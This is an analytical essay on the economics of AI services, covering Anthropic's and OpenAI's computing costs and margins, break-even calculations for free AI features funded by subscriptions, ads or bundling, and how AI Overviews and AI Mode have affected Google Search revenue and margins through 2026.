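Because Anthropic has mostly rented its computing, a shortage quickly raises its costs. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, about half of its computing expense. Rijo links this to its swing from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but Sacra's figures include about $2 billion of donation-matching charges in the same quarter. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of around $1.4 billion. Operating margin before such items and share-based pay fell from 19% to 15%, which is a better measure of the effect of the expensive computing.

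Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026, but Tully reports that it will now buy some chips itself and put them in data centres that other firms operate. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes five-year leases under the same programme with payments of $125.2 billion before interest, or about $25 billion a year. As owned chips replace rented ones, Anthropic will record more of its spending as depreciation, and its margins will depend partly on how long it assumes the chips will last.

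### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but some have leaked. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traces the audited 2025 figures to the writer Ed Zitron, whose reporting the Financial Times verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion and the operating loss was $20.92 billion. TechSpot gives cost of revenue as $7.5 billion, up from $2.65 billion in 2024, which makes the 2025 gross margin about 43%.

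Other figures for the same company are far from this:

| Measure of OpenAI's margin | What counts as a cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin, October 2025 | Running models for paying users | About 70% |
| Gross margin from the audited accounts, 2025 | The $7.5 billion booked as cost of revenue | About 43% |
| Gross margin as Sacra reports it | Includes inference, which Sacra puts at $8.4 billion for 2025 | 33% |

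In *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*, Muppidi reports that OpenAI's compute margin rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025. Fortune (2025) describes the margin as an internal figure. Because it excludes free users, it could keep rising while the company lost more and more on the free version of ChatGPT. It is a reasonable measure of whether subscriptions cover the cost of subscribers' own computing, but it doesn't show whether they also cover the cost of free users' computing.

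The reported numbers give conflicting clues about where OpenAI books the cost of inference for free users. Sacra's $8.4 billion figure for inference is $0.9 billion more than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue. If both numbers are right, OpenAI must book at least $0.9 billion of inference on another line, and marketing is an obvious candidate.

However, payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, suggest that little of the cost of free use is in marketing. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Microsoft received about 81% of cost of revenue, or $6.1 billion, and close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. TechSpot adds that $10.59 billion of the research budget went to Microsoft. Those two payments total $16.7 billion, or 49% of all costs, so marketing is unlikely to include a large payment to Microsoft. OpenAI could still have charged free use to marketing if other suppliers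 provided the computing. Sacra may also define inference more broadly than the auditors define cost of revenue.

Epoch AI had to make the same choice in its estimate. It subtracted $4 billion in inference costs from $6 billion in revenue, which leaves a gross margin of one third. It did not count computing for free users in its $0.5 billion for sales and marketing.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's gross margins are also hard to compare because, according to Sacra, the two companies account differently for sales through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company that keeps $20, and the computing costs $40. A lab that records $100 of revenue and counts the $20 as a marketing expense reports a gross margin of 60%. A lab that records only the $80 it receives reports 50%, though both have $40 left after the computing costs and the cloud company's share.

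## When does a free AI feature pay for itself?

A free AI feature pays for itself if it brings in or protects more money than it costs to serve. That money can come from free users who subscribe, advertisers, customers who pay more for a plan that includes the feature, or customers who would otherwise have left. The example firm has 100 million users, four million subscribers at $10 a month and a serving cost of half a cent per task, which is enough to calculate a break-even point for each of these sources.

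### Conversion to paid plans

A free user who makes 20 tasks a month costs the example firm $0.10. If she subscribes, the firm collects $10, spends $2 on ordinary cost of revenue and spends 50 cents on AI, because subscribers use the feature more. She now contributes $7.50 a month, and her ten cents of free use stops, so the firm is $7.60 better off. The break-even point is therefore:

*extra conversion needed = monthly AI cost of a free user ÷ (monthly contribution of a subscriber + monthly AI cost of a free user)*

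Ten cents divided by $7.60 is 1.3%, so the feature pays for itself if 13 of every 1,000 free users who try it are subscribing because of it. That is about 316,000 extra subscribers, 8% more than the firm has now. The $2 cost per subscriber is probably an overestimate, since much of the firm's cost of revenue goes to serving free users, and new subscribers were already free users. Halving it only lowers the threshold to 1.2%.

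The threshold is much more sensitive to serving cost, which makes free users dearer and converts less valuable at the same time:

| Serving cost per task | Free user's monthly AI cost | Convert's monthly contribution | Extra conversion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twentieth of a cent | $0.01 | $7.95 | 0.13 points |
| Half a cent | $0.10 | $7.50 | 1.3 points |
| One cent | $0.20 | $7.00 | 2.8 points |
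| Five cents | $1.00 | $3.00 | 25 points |

These figures cover only the cost of free users' AI use. Existing subscribers use another $1.2 million of AI a month, and if revenue from conversions had to cover that too, the threshold at half a cent would be about two points.

The 1.3 points is a running total of subscribers, not a monthly sign-up rate. If converts stay for a year, the feature has to lead about 0.11% of its free users to subscribe each month. If they leave after three months, the figure rises to 0.44%. In either case, the firm pays for computing from the first day, while subscribers take months to build up.

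For the example firm, which starts with a paying share of 4%, a gain of 1.3 points means a third more subscribers among the people who use the feature. A chatbot might achieve that with a much better model, but a "summarise" button seems unlikely to. The 4% starting share is close to ChatGPT's 4.4% in early 2026, when it had 800 million weekly users and a reported 35 million subscribers to its Plus and Pro plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), a study of how people respond to different pricing plans, puts free use at over 98%, both for ChatGPT and for rivals such as Claude. Survey data from the analyst firm Recon Analytics shows much higher paying shares, about 23% for ChatGPT and 43% for Claude, presumably because its respondents include fewer of the casual users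 whom OpenAI counts worldwide.

To measure the feature's effect on subscriptions, a firm has to withhold it from a random group of users. Comparing people who use the feature with people who don't would exaggerate its effect, because keen customers are more likely both to try new things and to subscribe. By the usual statistical standards, about 4,000 users in each group are enough to detect a rise in the subscription rate from 4% to 5.3%. Detecting a rise to only 4.13%, the threshold for the cheapest model in the table, takes about 360,000 in each, which is still easy for a firm with 24 million free users of the feature.

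The test also has to count subscribers who cancel because the free version has become good enough, since each one offsets one convert. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies* cites work by Cao, Chintagunta and Li (2023) on mobile apps, in which a free option lowered the perceived value of subscribing and led to fewer subscriptions.

### Advertising

An advertiser usually pays a price per thousand views, so the break-even point is:

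*share of answers that must carry an ad = serving cost per answer ÷ revenue per ad view*

At $25 per thousand views, an ad earns 2.5 cents per view, so one ad in every five answers covers a serving cost of half a cent per answer. The example firm's free users run 480 million tasks a month. Ads on a fifth of them would get 96 million views and earn $2.4 million, which equals the free users' share of the bill. Breaking even would take one ad per 50 answers if each answer cost a twentieth of a cent to serve, and two ads per answer if each cost five cents.

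OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, on the free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. The ads are labelled cards below the answer. OpenAI gave the cost of serving these tiers as a reason, writing that they need "significant infrastructure and ongoing investment". *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that free users could also switch the ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI was in effect accepting lower computing use in place of ad revenue.

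The $25 price is a reasonable rough figure for the spring of 2026. ChatGPT ads started at about $60 per thousand views, with a minimum purchase of $200,000. The Keyword, a news site, reported that the price soon fell to between $15 and $40, with some partners paying $25 to $35.

One ad in five answers is also within the very wide range that trackers have measured in the United States. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* found ads on 14% of American desktop responses in May and 26% in June. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* gives about half the June figure. The search-software company SE Ranking found ads on 26% of more than 50,000 prompts, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*, but all the prompts were about things people buy, so the share across all use must be lower. Batista (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have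 Ads?*, recorded ads on 49% of American responses on May 26, on almost none anywhere in mid-June, and on 51% of American responses in the week to July 3. All four companies sell tools to marketers, and OpenAI was changing the ad load from week to week, so any single reading is weak evidence.

OpenAI's ad revenue is better evidence, and it is much less encouraging. On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about $1 per user per year. By October 21, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, EconoTimes reported in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*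 (2026). Divided among 1.2 billion users, that is $1.67 to $2.50 per user per year, though the upper figure may be a seasonal peak.

Serving a free user costs about $5 a year in inference, an estimate from a working paper by the marketing researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, which Rijo (2026) covers in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. If that is right, ads covered about a fifth of the cost of free use in August and between a third and a half by early December. (Weekly users include paying subscribers, so the share for free users alone is slightly higher.)

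At $25 per thousand views, earning $1 a year from a user takes only 40 ad views, less than one a week. Breaking even at $5 would take 200, or about four a week. ChatGPT fell short in August partly because most of the world had few or no ads. Ads reached the United Kingdom in June, Brazil and Mexico in August, and the European Union only on August 24. At launch, OpenAI also limited ads to logged-in adults and kept them out of conversations about health and politics. Revenue per user should rise as ads spread to more countries and conversations, and it has already risen.

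A bigger worry is that $25 per thousand views may not last. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service system in which advertisers bid for clicks. Similarweb puts the click rate in June at 0.50%, against about 6.4% for Google search ads. At that rate, a thousand views bring five clicks, so revenue per thousand views is five times the price of a click. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don't Know What 'Good' Looks Like* (Osmundson, 2026) found prices from $3 to $22 a click and no official benchmark to explain the spread. The largest account whose prices are public paid $1.72 a click, which at that click rate would be $8.60 per thousand views.

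| Price of an ad | Revenue per thousand views | Answers needing an ad to cover half a cent |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price, February 2026 | $60 | 8% |
| Reported spring price | $25 | 20% |
| $3 a click | $15 | 33% |
| $1.72 a click | $8.60 | 58% |
| $0.26 a click | $1.30 | Nearly four ads per answer |

The last row comes from Kaiser and Schulze, who tried to estimate what a click is worth. They tracked sales at 1,898 online shops for the 60 weeks ending August 22, 2026. In US traffic, a visit from a paid ChatGPT ad brought the shop $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a paid Google search ad. For ChatGPT ads to return as much per dollar as Google's, a click would have to cost about $0.26, less than a sixth of what the known account paid. If shops reach the same conclusion, they will bid less.

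The study covered only shops, but eight of the ten biggest ChatGPT advertisers on Similarweb's June list were software or business-service companies. A company selling a $10,000 software contract can afford to pay far more for a click than a shoe shop can. The study also valued visits, so it would miss someone who saw an ad, did not click and bought a week later. I would treat $0.26 as an estimate for retail, not for the whole business.

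OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 from all its products, including subscriptions and sales to businesses. Its operating loss includes training and research. Because these figures don't isolate free users, neither a large loss nor fast-growing revenue is evidence of whether free ChatGPT can pay for itself.

### Choosing between ads and subscriptions

So far ads and subscriptions have looked like two separate sources of money, but an ad may drive away someone who would have subscribed. The model in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* deals with that conflict. Each time a free user asks a question, the operator chooses between an answer with an ad and one without. The ad earns money now. The ad-free answer earns nothing now but adds to the user's good experience of the product, and she subscribes once that experience passes a threshold. Ads build up too, and make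 her more likely to leave for good. The operator should show the ad only if:

*expected ad revenue now ≥ expected future value after an ad-free answer − expected future value after an answer with an ad*

Future values are discounted because money later is worth less than money now. The result is a cutoff for showing ads. The operator should show them to people who don't mind them and on lucrative questions, such as which mattress to buy, but not to people who dislike them or on questions where a good answer makes a strong impression.

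In the example firm, a convert who stays for a year is worth about $91 (12 months at $7.60), and an ad view earns 2.5 cents. Ignoring discounting, an ad-free answer is worth more than the ad if it raises the user's chance of subscribing by more than about one in 3,600. An increase that small is plausible for someone who uses the product every day and is already looking at the price page. It is unrealistic for the great majority who will never pay, so the firm should show them the ad.

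For users close to subscribing, a higher inference cost per free answer favours leaving out ads, because an ad doesn't reduce that cost and a subscription ends the free use. But a higher cost per *paid* answer favours showing ads, because it makes a subscriber less profitable and so less worth waiting for.

The example firm's monthly gain from a convert is $8, minus the AI cost of serving her as a subscriber, plus the AI cost it saves by no longer serving her as a free user. If free use rose from ten cents to 50 cents a month, the gain would rise from $7.60 to $8.00. If a subscriber's use rose from 50 cents to $2.50, the gain would fall to $5.60. A higher token price raises the cost of a subscriber more, since she runs 100 tasks and a free user runs 20. At one cent a task, the gain would be $7.20. Higher computing prices therefore make ads slightly more attractive to this firm, even though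 its free users pay nothing.

In a simulation of the model with 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads on every answer earned more at first, but users left faster and fewer subscribed, and going ad-free later did not reverse these losses. Never showing ads did badly when free answers were expensive or ads were unusually lucrative. In the theory, stronger rivals push the operator towards ad-free answers because annoyed users can switch to a rival. Users do have ad-free alternatives. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of official documentation as of May 2026, found no advertising product inside the Gemini app, Grok or DeepSeek.

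Much of this follows from the assumption that only ad-free answers build up good experience. A helpful answer with a small ad card underneath presumably also teaches the user something about the product, and if so, the model overstates the harm from ads. The model also has only one operator and treats its rivals as a fixed alternative. The simulation uses assumed numbers instead of estimates from a company's data.

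There is little evidence on how people actually react to ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that, of 409 AI answer service users polled, 83% said they would stay on free tiers with ads and 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. If 6% of the example firm's free users switched, they would bring in about 46 cents a month per free user, more than four times the cost of serving that user. The ads would then be worth running even if they earned no revenue themselves. But more people say they will pay than actually do, and Recon Analytics expects ads to have no material effect on ChatGPT's paying share through the end of 2027.

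Ads may also have a drawback for OpenAI. Kaiser and Schulze compared countries where ChatGPT had started showing ads with EU countries, where it had not, and estimated that the unsponsored visits ChatGPT sends to shops fell by 6% to 8% once ads arrived. The drop would hurt OpenAI if it came from users turning to ChatGPT less for shopping, but not if they clicked the ad instead of the ordinary link.

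Ji and colleagues instead ask how good the free answers should be. In their model, one company sets the quality, ad load and price of every plan. Without ads, it gives nothing useful to people who would pay little, partly because a decent cheap plan would tempt richer customers to trade down. Ad revenue makes some of these people worth serving. The middle plans, with some ads and a moderate price, get worse, which lets the company charge more for the ad-free plan. When computing gets cheaper, the company offers better answers with fewer ads. If costs fall far enough, total ad revenue still rises, because each remaining ad appears beside a more useful answer. That last result assumes that better answers make ads more valuable. This is plausible, since a better model should understand what someone wants to buy, but no one has measured it directly.

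### Bundling the feature into a paid plan

Software companies bundle because differences in how much customers value each product average out across a large bundle. *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) considers a seller with many digital products that cost nothing to copy. Suppose that people's valuations of each product are spread evenly between $0 and $1. If the seller offers one product alone, the best price is 50 cents, half the people buy, and revenue is 25 cents per person. Now suppose the seller bundles hundreds of such products. One customer loves the news service and ignores the horoscope, and another does the reverse, but almost everybody values the bundle at close to 50 cents per product. The seller can charge a little less than that and sell to nearly everyone, which almost doubles revenue per product.

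The paper proves that this holds for a wide range of valuations as long as customers' tastes for the products are independent. As the bundle grows, the seller's profit per product rises to its maximum.

They also prove that a high enough cost per copy reverses the result. In the evenly spread case, a very large bundle stops being worthwhile once each copy costs 41 cents. The threshold is far lower for products that few people want. If 99% of customers place no value on a product and the rest value it at up to $1, the threshold is 0.41 cents. The bundle gives everyone a copy, so the seller pays for 99 unwanted copies for each customer who wants one.

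An AI feature in an office plan might be worth $5 a month to 30% of users and $0.50 to the other 70%, an average of $1.85. Sold separately, it would earn the most at $5, which brings in $1.50 per user. In a large bundle, the firm can earn up to $1.85 per user from the feature, so bundling earns more.

With a serving cost of $1 a month for each user who has the feature, the bundle now yields $0.85 per user. Separate sale yields $1.20, because the firm earns $4 from each of the 30% who buy and spends nothing on the others. The two yield the same amount when the cost is $0.50, which is what the feature is worth to the less interested group. Above that, the firm spends more on serving that group than it can earn from them.

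This calculation assumes that the less interested 70% use the feature as much as the enthusiasts. A carmaker that puts a heated seat in every car pays for it whether or not the driver is ever cold, but inference costs money only when someone triggers it. So the answer depends on how much the 70% use it:

| Monthly AI cost of a low-value user | Profit per user, bundled | Profit per user, sold separately |
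|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.55 | $1.20 |
| $0.20 | $1.41 | $1.20 |
| $0.50 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| $1.00 | $0.85 | $1.20 |

Bundling is the better choice when the low-value users cost less than half as much as the enthusiasts, who cost $1 in every row. This seems likely for a button that people have to press. It is much less likely for a feature that runs by itself, such as a summary at the top of every document, even with the same model and plan. The firm then pays for everyone who opens a document, including those who scroll past the summary.

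The averaging works only if tastes are independent. If the people who would pay most for AI also value the rest of the plan most, differences between customers do not cancel out, and Bakos and Brynjolfsson show that a menu of bundles aimed at different groups then does better than a single bundle. The firm must also raise the price of the plan, as some office suites have done, to capture the $1.85.

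Subscribers' AI use costs the example firm an average of 30 cents a month for each of its four million subscribers, so a price rise of 30 cents a month would cover it if nobody cancelled. If the firm raises the price by $1, it still comes out ahead on its subscribers as long as fewer than 8% cancel. If it doesn't raise the price, the feature covers the cost of subscribers' use if it keeps 150,000 of them (3.75%) from cancelling.

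### Heavy users on a flat price

These calculations all use averages, and under a flat price a small group of heavy users can raise the average considerably. A subscriber to the example firm's $10 plan stops being profitable when her AI use costs the firm $8 a month, which is 1,600 tasks. That is about 53 tasks a day, more than most people would start by pressing a button.

A script that calls the model once every ten seconds makes about 259,000 requests a month, which cost nearly $1,300 at half a cent each. If six in every thousand subscribers ran such a script, they would wipe out the gross profit from the other 994, even if each of those cost only 25 cents to serve. Agents have a similar effect without any abuse. With caching, the 20-step agent described earlier cost 26 times as much as a single answer, so a subscriber who gives the same 100 tasks to an agent costs $13 a month instead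 of 50 cents.

A flat price encourages people to use the feature even for tasks of little value to them, because each extra task costs them nothing. It also attracts people who expect to use the feature constantly, since the plan is a bargain for them, while people who would use it twice a week don't subscribe. If the firm raises the price to cover the heavy users, more light users leave and the average cost per user rises again.

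An expensive plan can lose more money than a cheap one for that reason, as OpenAI found with its $200 plan. Rijo calculates that a request with long hidden reasoning costs 11 cents. At that rate, $200 covers about 1,800 requests a month, or 60 a day, and the people who choose a $200 plan are the ones who might make that many. Usage limits are the obvious way to prevent these losses.

Advertising works better with heavy users, because each extra answer is another chance to show an ad. The fiftieth ad of the day is probably worth less to the advertiser than the first, but it still has some value.

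### The defensive argument

Managers often defend a free AI feature by pointing out that customers would leave without it. If a rival offers the feature, the firm shouldn't compare its profits with last year's. It should compare them with what it would earn after customers had moved to the rival:

*the feature pays if the gross profit that would otherwise be lost > the cost of the feature*

The example firm's AI bill of $3.6 million a month is 11.25% of its original gross profit of $32 million. The feature pays for itself if the firm would lose more than 11.25% of its subscribers without it. The fall in gross profit to $28.4 million appears in the firm's accounts, but the avoided loss does not.

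Suppose that there are two such firms, and that a firm without the feature loses 15% of its subscribers to a rival that has it. One firm's monthly gross profit is then:

| | Rival offers the feature | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm offers the feature | $28.4 million | $33.0 million |
| Firm does not | $27.2 million | $32.0 million |

The firm earns more by offering the feature, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both offer it and earn $28.4 million each, although each would have earned $32 million if neither had offered it. Managers are therefore right that the feature protects profit, even though AI has made both companies less profitable, as investors believe. If only 5% of subscribers would switch, neither firm should offer the feature.

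The argument is plausible because switching between web applications is often easy, and a customer who gets a decent summary button with her office suite has little reason to pay for a separate summarising app. In *Bundling and Competition on the Internet*, Bakos and Brynjolfsson (2000) extended their earlier model to competing sellers and found an advantage for large bundles that again depends on very low marginal costs. That advantage shrinks as an AI feature gets more expensive to run.

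A company's accounts do not record the customers that a free AI feature kept from cancelling. A firm can partly estimate their number by withholding the feature from a random group of subscribers and seeing how many more of them cancel. But many business customers sign annual contracts and will not leave during a three-month test. Nor can a test show what would happen if a rival spent the next two years advertising a feature that the firm lacked. Launching the feature in different countries at different times would help, as it helped Kaiser and Schulze, but this also measures effects over months, not years. Without such evidence, a manager can justify almost any expense by assuming that enough customers would have left.

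The argument that a free AI feature pays for itself by keeping customers is most convincing for products a chatbot could replace entirely, as it might replace a search engine. It is weaker for file storage, which customers would probably keep with or without an AI feature.

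## Has AI in search squeezed Google's margins?

Google Search is the largest test so far of AI in a free product. Advertisers pay for nearly all of it, so ad revenue has to cover the cost of each AI answer. Analysts tried to estimate that cost in early 2023, before Google added chatbot answers to Search.

### The forecasts of 2023

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. That month John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) probably cost about ten times as much as a keyword search. He did not give a dollar figure. He expected the gap to shrink quickly and called it a problem for a couple of years at worst.

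Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that Google's 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 had cost about a fifth of a cent each. They projected that if a chatbot answered half of those searches in about 50 words, Google's expenses would rise by $6 billion by 2024. That is about 0.36 cents per AI answer, so a search with an AI answer would cost nearly three times as much as one without.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that ChatGPT cost 0.36 cents per reply, almost exactly the figure implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast. But SemiAnalysis assumed that Google handled 320,000 searches a second, or about ten trillion a year, and that every one of them got a reply. That came to $36 billion a year, plus more than $100 billion for the servers. This estimate was for adding ChatGPT to Search unchanged. SemiAnalysis estimated $3 billion for a version adapted to Google's own chips.

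The $36 billion forecast is six times the $6 billion one because it is based on ten trillion AI answers rather than 1.65 trillion, at the same cost per answer. Both forecasts were conditional, and Google had not met their conditions by 2024. It launched AI answers in American search results in May 2024 and showed them on a minority of searches.

Alphabet reports Search in its Google Services segment, along with YouTube, Android, devices and consumer subscriptions. That segment's operating margin rose over the same period, from about 33% in 2022 to about 40% in 2024. Some of the rise came from job cuts and from Alphabet's decision in 2023 to depreciate its servers over a longer period. AI answers were still too rare to have much effect either way.

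### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google offers two kinds of free AI answer in Search. An AI Overview is a short summary above the ordinary links, and Google decides which searches get one. AI Mode is a separate conversational page where the user can ask follow-up questions. Google opened it to all American users in May 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*), and it had more than 75 million daily users by that autumn (Alphabet, 2025, *Earnings Call Transcript*). In December 2025 Google began letting phone users move straight from an Overview into AI Mode, and by July 2026 chief executive Sundar Pichai was describing the two as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

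AI Overviews and AI Mode probably cost quite different amounts to serve. Many people type the same search, so Google can presumably generate one Overview and show it to all of them. An AI Mode conversation is specific to one user, and the model has to process it again at each follow-up. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said that AI Mode queries were three times as long as traditional searches, that a significant portion led to a follow-up question, and that nearly one in six used voice or images.

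AI Overviews and AI Mode earn different amounts. Google told investors in 2025 that searches with AI Overviews made money at about the same rate as searches without them. In February 2026, chief business officer Philipp Schindler said the company was in the early stages of experimenting with ads in AI Mode, such as ads below the answer. As AI Mode grows, Google is therefore moving some searches from a page full of well-tested ads to one with few.

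### The cost of an answer has fallen

Pichai said in February 2026 that Google had cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025 by changing the models, improving efficiency and using its machines more fully. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held on April 29, he said that the cost of "core AI responses" in Search had fallen by more than 30% since AI Overviews and AI Mode moved to Gemini 3. AI Overviews moved only in late January, so for them the fall took about three months.

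Both figures are percentages without a starting cost, and Google did not define a core response. They also don't show whether the total bill fell, because usage has grown. For the same money, a 78% cut lets Google serve about 4.5 times as many tokens, and a 30% cut lets it serve 1.4 times as many answers. In the United States, daily AI Mode queries per user doubled between launch and early 2026, and the number of users was also rising.

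Even so, a rough calculation suggests that the bill is now small next to Search revenue. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than five trillion searches a year. Its "Search & other" revenue, which includes some ads in Gmail, Maps and the Play store, came to about $250 billion in the four quarters to September 2026, or roughly five cents per search. The table shows what an AI answer on every one of five trillion searches would cost:

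| Added cost per AI answer | Where the figure comes from | Cost per year | Share of Search revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 cents | Rough hardware cost of a median Gemini prompt, scaled up from Google's energy data | $1.5 billion | 0.6% |
| 0.045 cents | List price of a short summary on Claude Haiku 5.5 | $2.3 billion | 0.9% |
| 0.36 cents | Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis, 2023 | $18 billion | 7% |
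| 1.8 cents | Hennessy's ratio applied to Morgan Stanley's cost of a search | $90 billion | 36% |

At the 2023 cost, AI answers on every search would have cut Search's margin by about seven points. At today's cost for a small model, they would cut it by less than one. AI Mode may well exceed the figures in the top two rows, because it runs several searches for one question and uses larger models. But Google doesn't put an AI answer on every search, which reduces the effect on margin.

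### Four quarters of results

Search revenue growth and the operating margin of Google Services over the past year were as follows:

| Quarter | Search revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Services operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% | 41.9% | 39% |
| Q1 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% | 45.3% | 42% |
| Q2 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% | 42% to 45% (estimate) | 40% |
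| Q3 2026 | $63.4 billion | 12% | 40.7% | 38.5% |

The second-quarter revenue figure comes from PPC Land (2026). The margin for that quarter is an estimate, worked back from Alphabet's total operating profit of $40.8 billion. It assumes that Google Cloud's margin and the losses in the rest of the company were between their levels in the quarters before and after.

On these figures, the margin was higher in every quarter than a year earlier, including the quarter that alarmed investors. But regulators' fines distort the third-quarter comparison. Alphabet (2025) reported an operating profit of $33.5 billion for Services in the third quarter of 2025, after a $3.5 billion charge for a European Commission fine. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded $1.0 billion for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Without the fines, and assuming that Alphabet charged the 2026 fines to Services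 too, the margin fell from about 42.5% to about 41.7%.

That is a small decline, but it reversed a trend. In both the fourth quarter and the following first quarter, the margin had been about three percentage points higher than a year earlier.

Alphabet's gross margin also rose while AI spread through Search. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue grew 22% from a year earlier, while cost of revenue grew 14% to $41.3 billion, so gross margin rose from about 60% to 62.4%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it had risen from about 58% a year earlier to just under 60%. Google's payments to partners, such as phone makers and browsers, for sending it searches grew only 11% in the first quarter. The rest of cost of revenue grew 15%, which chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi attributed to depreciation, YouTube content and employee pay. AI servers probably contributed to the higher costs, but sales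 rose faster.

These gross margins cover the whole company, including Cloud. Alphabet does not publish a gross margin for Services or any margin for Search alone. It also books a growing amount of depreciation under research and development, where expenses rose 26% in the first quarter.

### The third quarter of 2026

On October 28, 2026, Alphabet reported that Search revenue had grown 12%, to $63.35 billion. Growth had slowed, and revenue was less than analysts had forecast. However, Pichai said the same day that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

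Schindler told investors that search growth had slowed partly because AI Mode queries earn less than ordinary searches for now, and he also pointed to currency effects. Southern (2026) noted in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that growth had slowed for the second quarter in a row. The day after Schindler's remarks, Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004, and the company lost about $482 billion in market value.

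Alphabet's quarterly filing lets us check Schindler's explanation. It reports paid clicks (how often users click on ads in Search and on Google's other properties) and cost per click (the average amount that advertisers pay for each one). Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, took both from the filing:

| Change on a year earlier | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
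| Paid clicks | +8% | +11% |
| Cost per click | +4% | +4% |

In the last three months, clicks grew 8% and prices grew 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in Search revenue. Clicks grew 11% over the full nine months, so they must have grown 12% or 13% in the first half. Prices rose at the same rate all year, so the slowdown came entirely from clicks.

This weakens the currency explanation, because exchange rates change how many dollars a click in Paris or Tokyo brings in but not how many people click. Currency did raise reported growth in the earlier quarters. Alphabet's total revenue grew 22% in the first quarter but 19% at constant exchange rates, and in the second quarter the gap was only one point. If Search got the same lift, its underlying growth in the first quarter was nearer 16% than 19%, so part of the fall to 12% came from losing that lift.

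The 2026 growth rates were also measured against increasingly strong quarters in 2025, when search revenue grew by about 10% in the first quarter, 12% in the second and nearly 15% in the third. Over the two years to the same quarters of 2026, it grew 31%, 31% and 28%. Growth slowed on this measure too, but much less than year-on-year growth, which fell from 19% to 12%.

### More cost per query, or less revenue?

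AI could squeeze Google's margin on Search by making each query more expensive to answer or by reducing the revenue each query earns. Most of the evidence points to the second.

Leaving out the fines, costs in Google's Services segment grew by about 10% in the first quarter of 2026 and about 12% in the third, while revenue growth fell from 16% to 11%. The higher costs would have been enough to stop the margin rising much further, but slower revenue growth hurt it more. Some of the extra cost may have nothing to do with answering queries, since the segment's costs also include YouTube shows and marketing.

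The size of the two effects per query gives another. At about five cents of revenue per search, an AI Mode query that earns 20% less than an ordinary one loses Google a whole cent. Serving a short answer on a small model costs around a twentieth of that. Even the 0.36 cents of the 2023 forecasts is only about a third of it. (The 20% is an illustration, as Google has not said how much less an AI Mode query earns.)

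Profit can rise even when revenue per search falls. Suppose that 100 ordinary searches earn five cents each, or $5.00 in total. If AI Mode attracts 15 extra searches that earn two cents each, average revenue per search falls by 8%, but total revenue rises to $5.30. Profit also rises, because the extra searches cost far less than two cents each to answer. If 15 of the original 100 searches move to AI Mode instead, the average falls by a similar 9%, but total revenue falls to $4.55 and profit falls too.

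Google has said since 2025 that AI Mode adds to total queries, which is consistent with record query growth. But extra queries would not explain why click growth slowed just as query growth sped up. Most likely, AI Mode brings in new questions and also replaces some searches on which people used to click ads.

The missing clicks may have other explanations. Schindler said in February that Gemini had helped Google show fewer irrelevant ads, and advertisers may pay more per click for fewer, better clicks. Advertisers may also have been spending more cautiously. Alphabet does not disclose query growth, so outsiders cannot be sure that average revenue per query fell. It fell only if queries grew by more than 12%. If they grew 15%, revenue per query fell by about 3% and paid clicks per query by about 6%.

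Whether the gap lasts matters more than its present size. Google has closed a similar gap before, with YouTube Shorts. These short videos at first earned much less than ordinary YouTube videos, but Schindler said in February 2026 that they now earned more per hour watched in several countries, including the United States. AI Mode is at an earlier stage. In the spring Google was still testing ad formats, including a pilot that lets retailers show a special offer to people who are ready to buy. Rijo reports that Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries in the week of the results. Advertisers can also learn more about what a person wants from a longer question.

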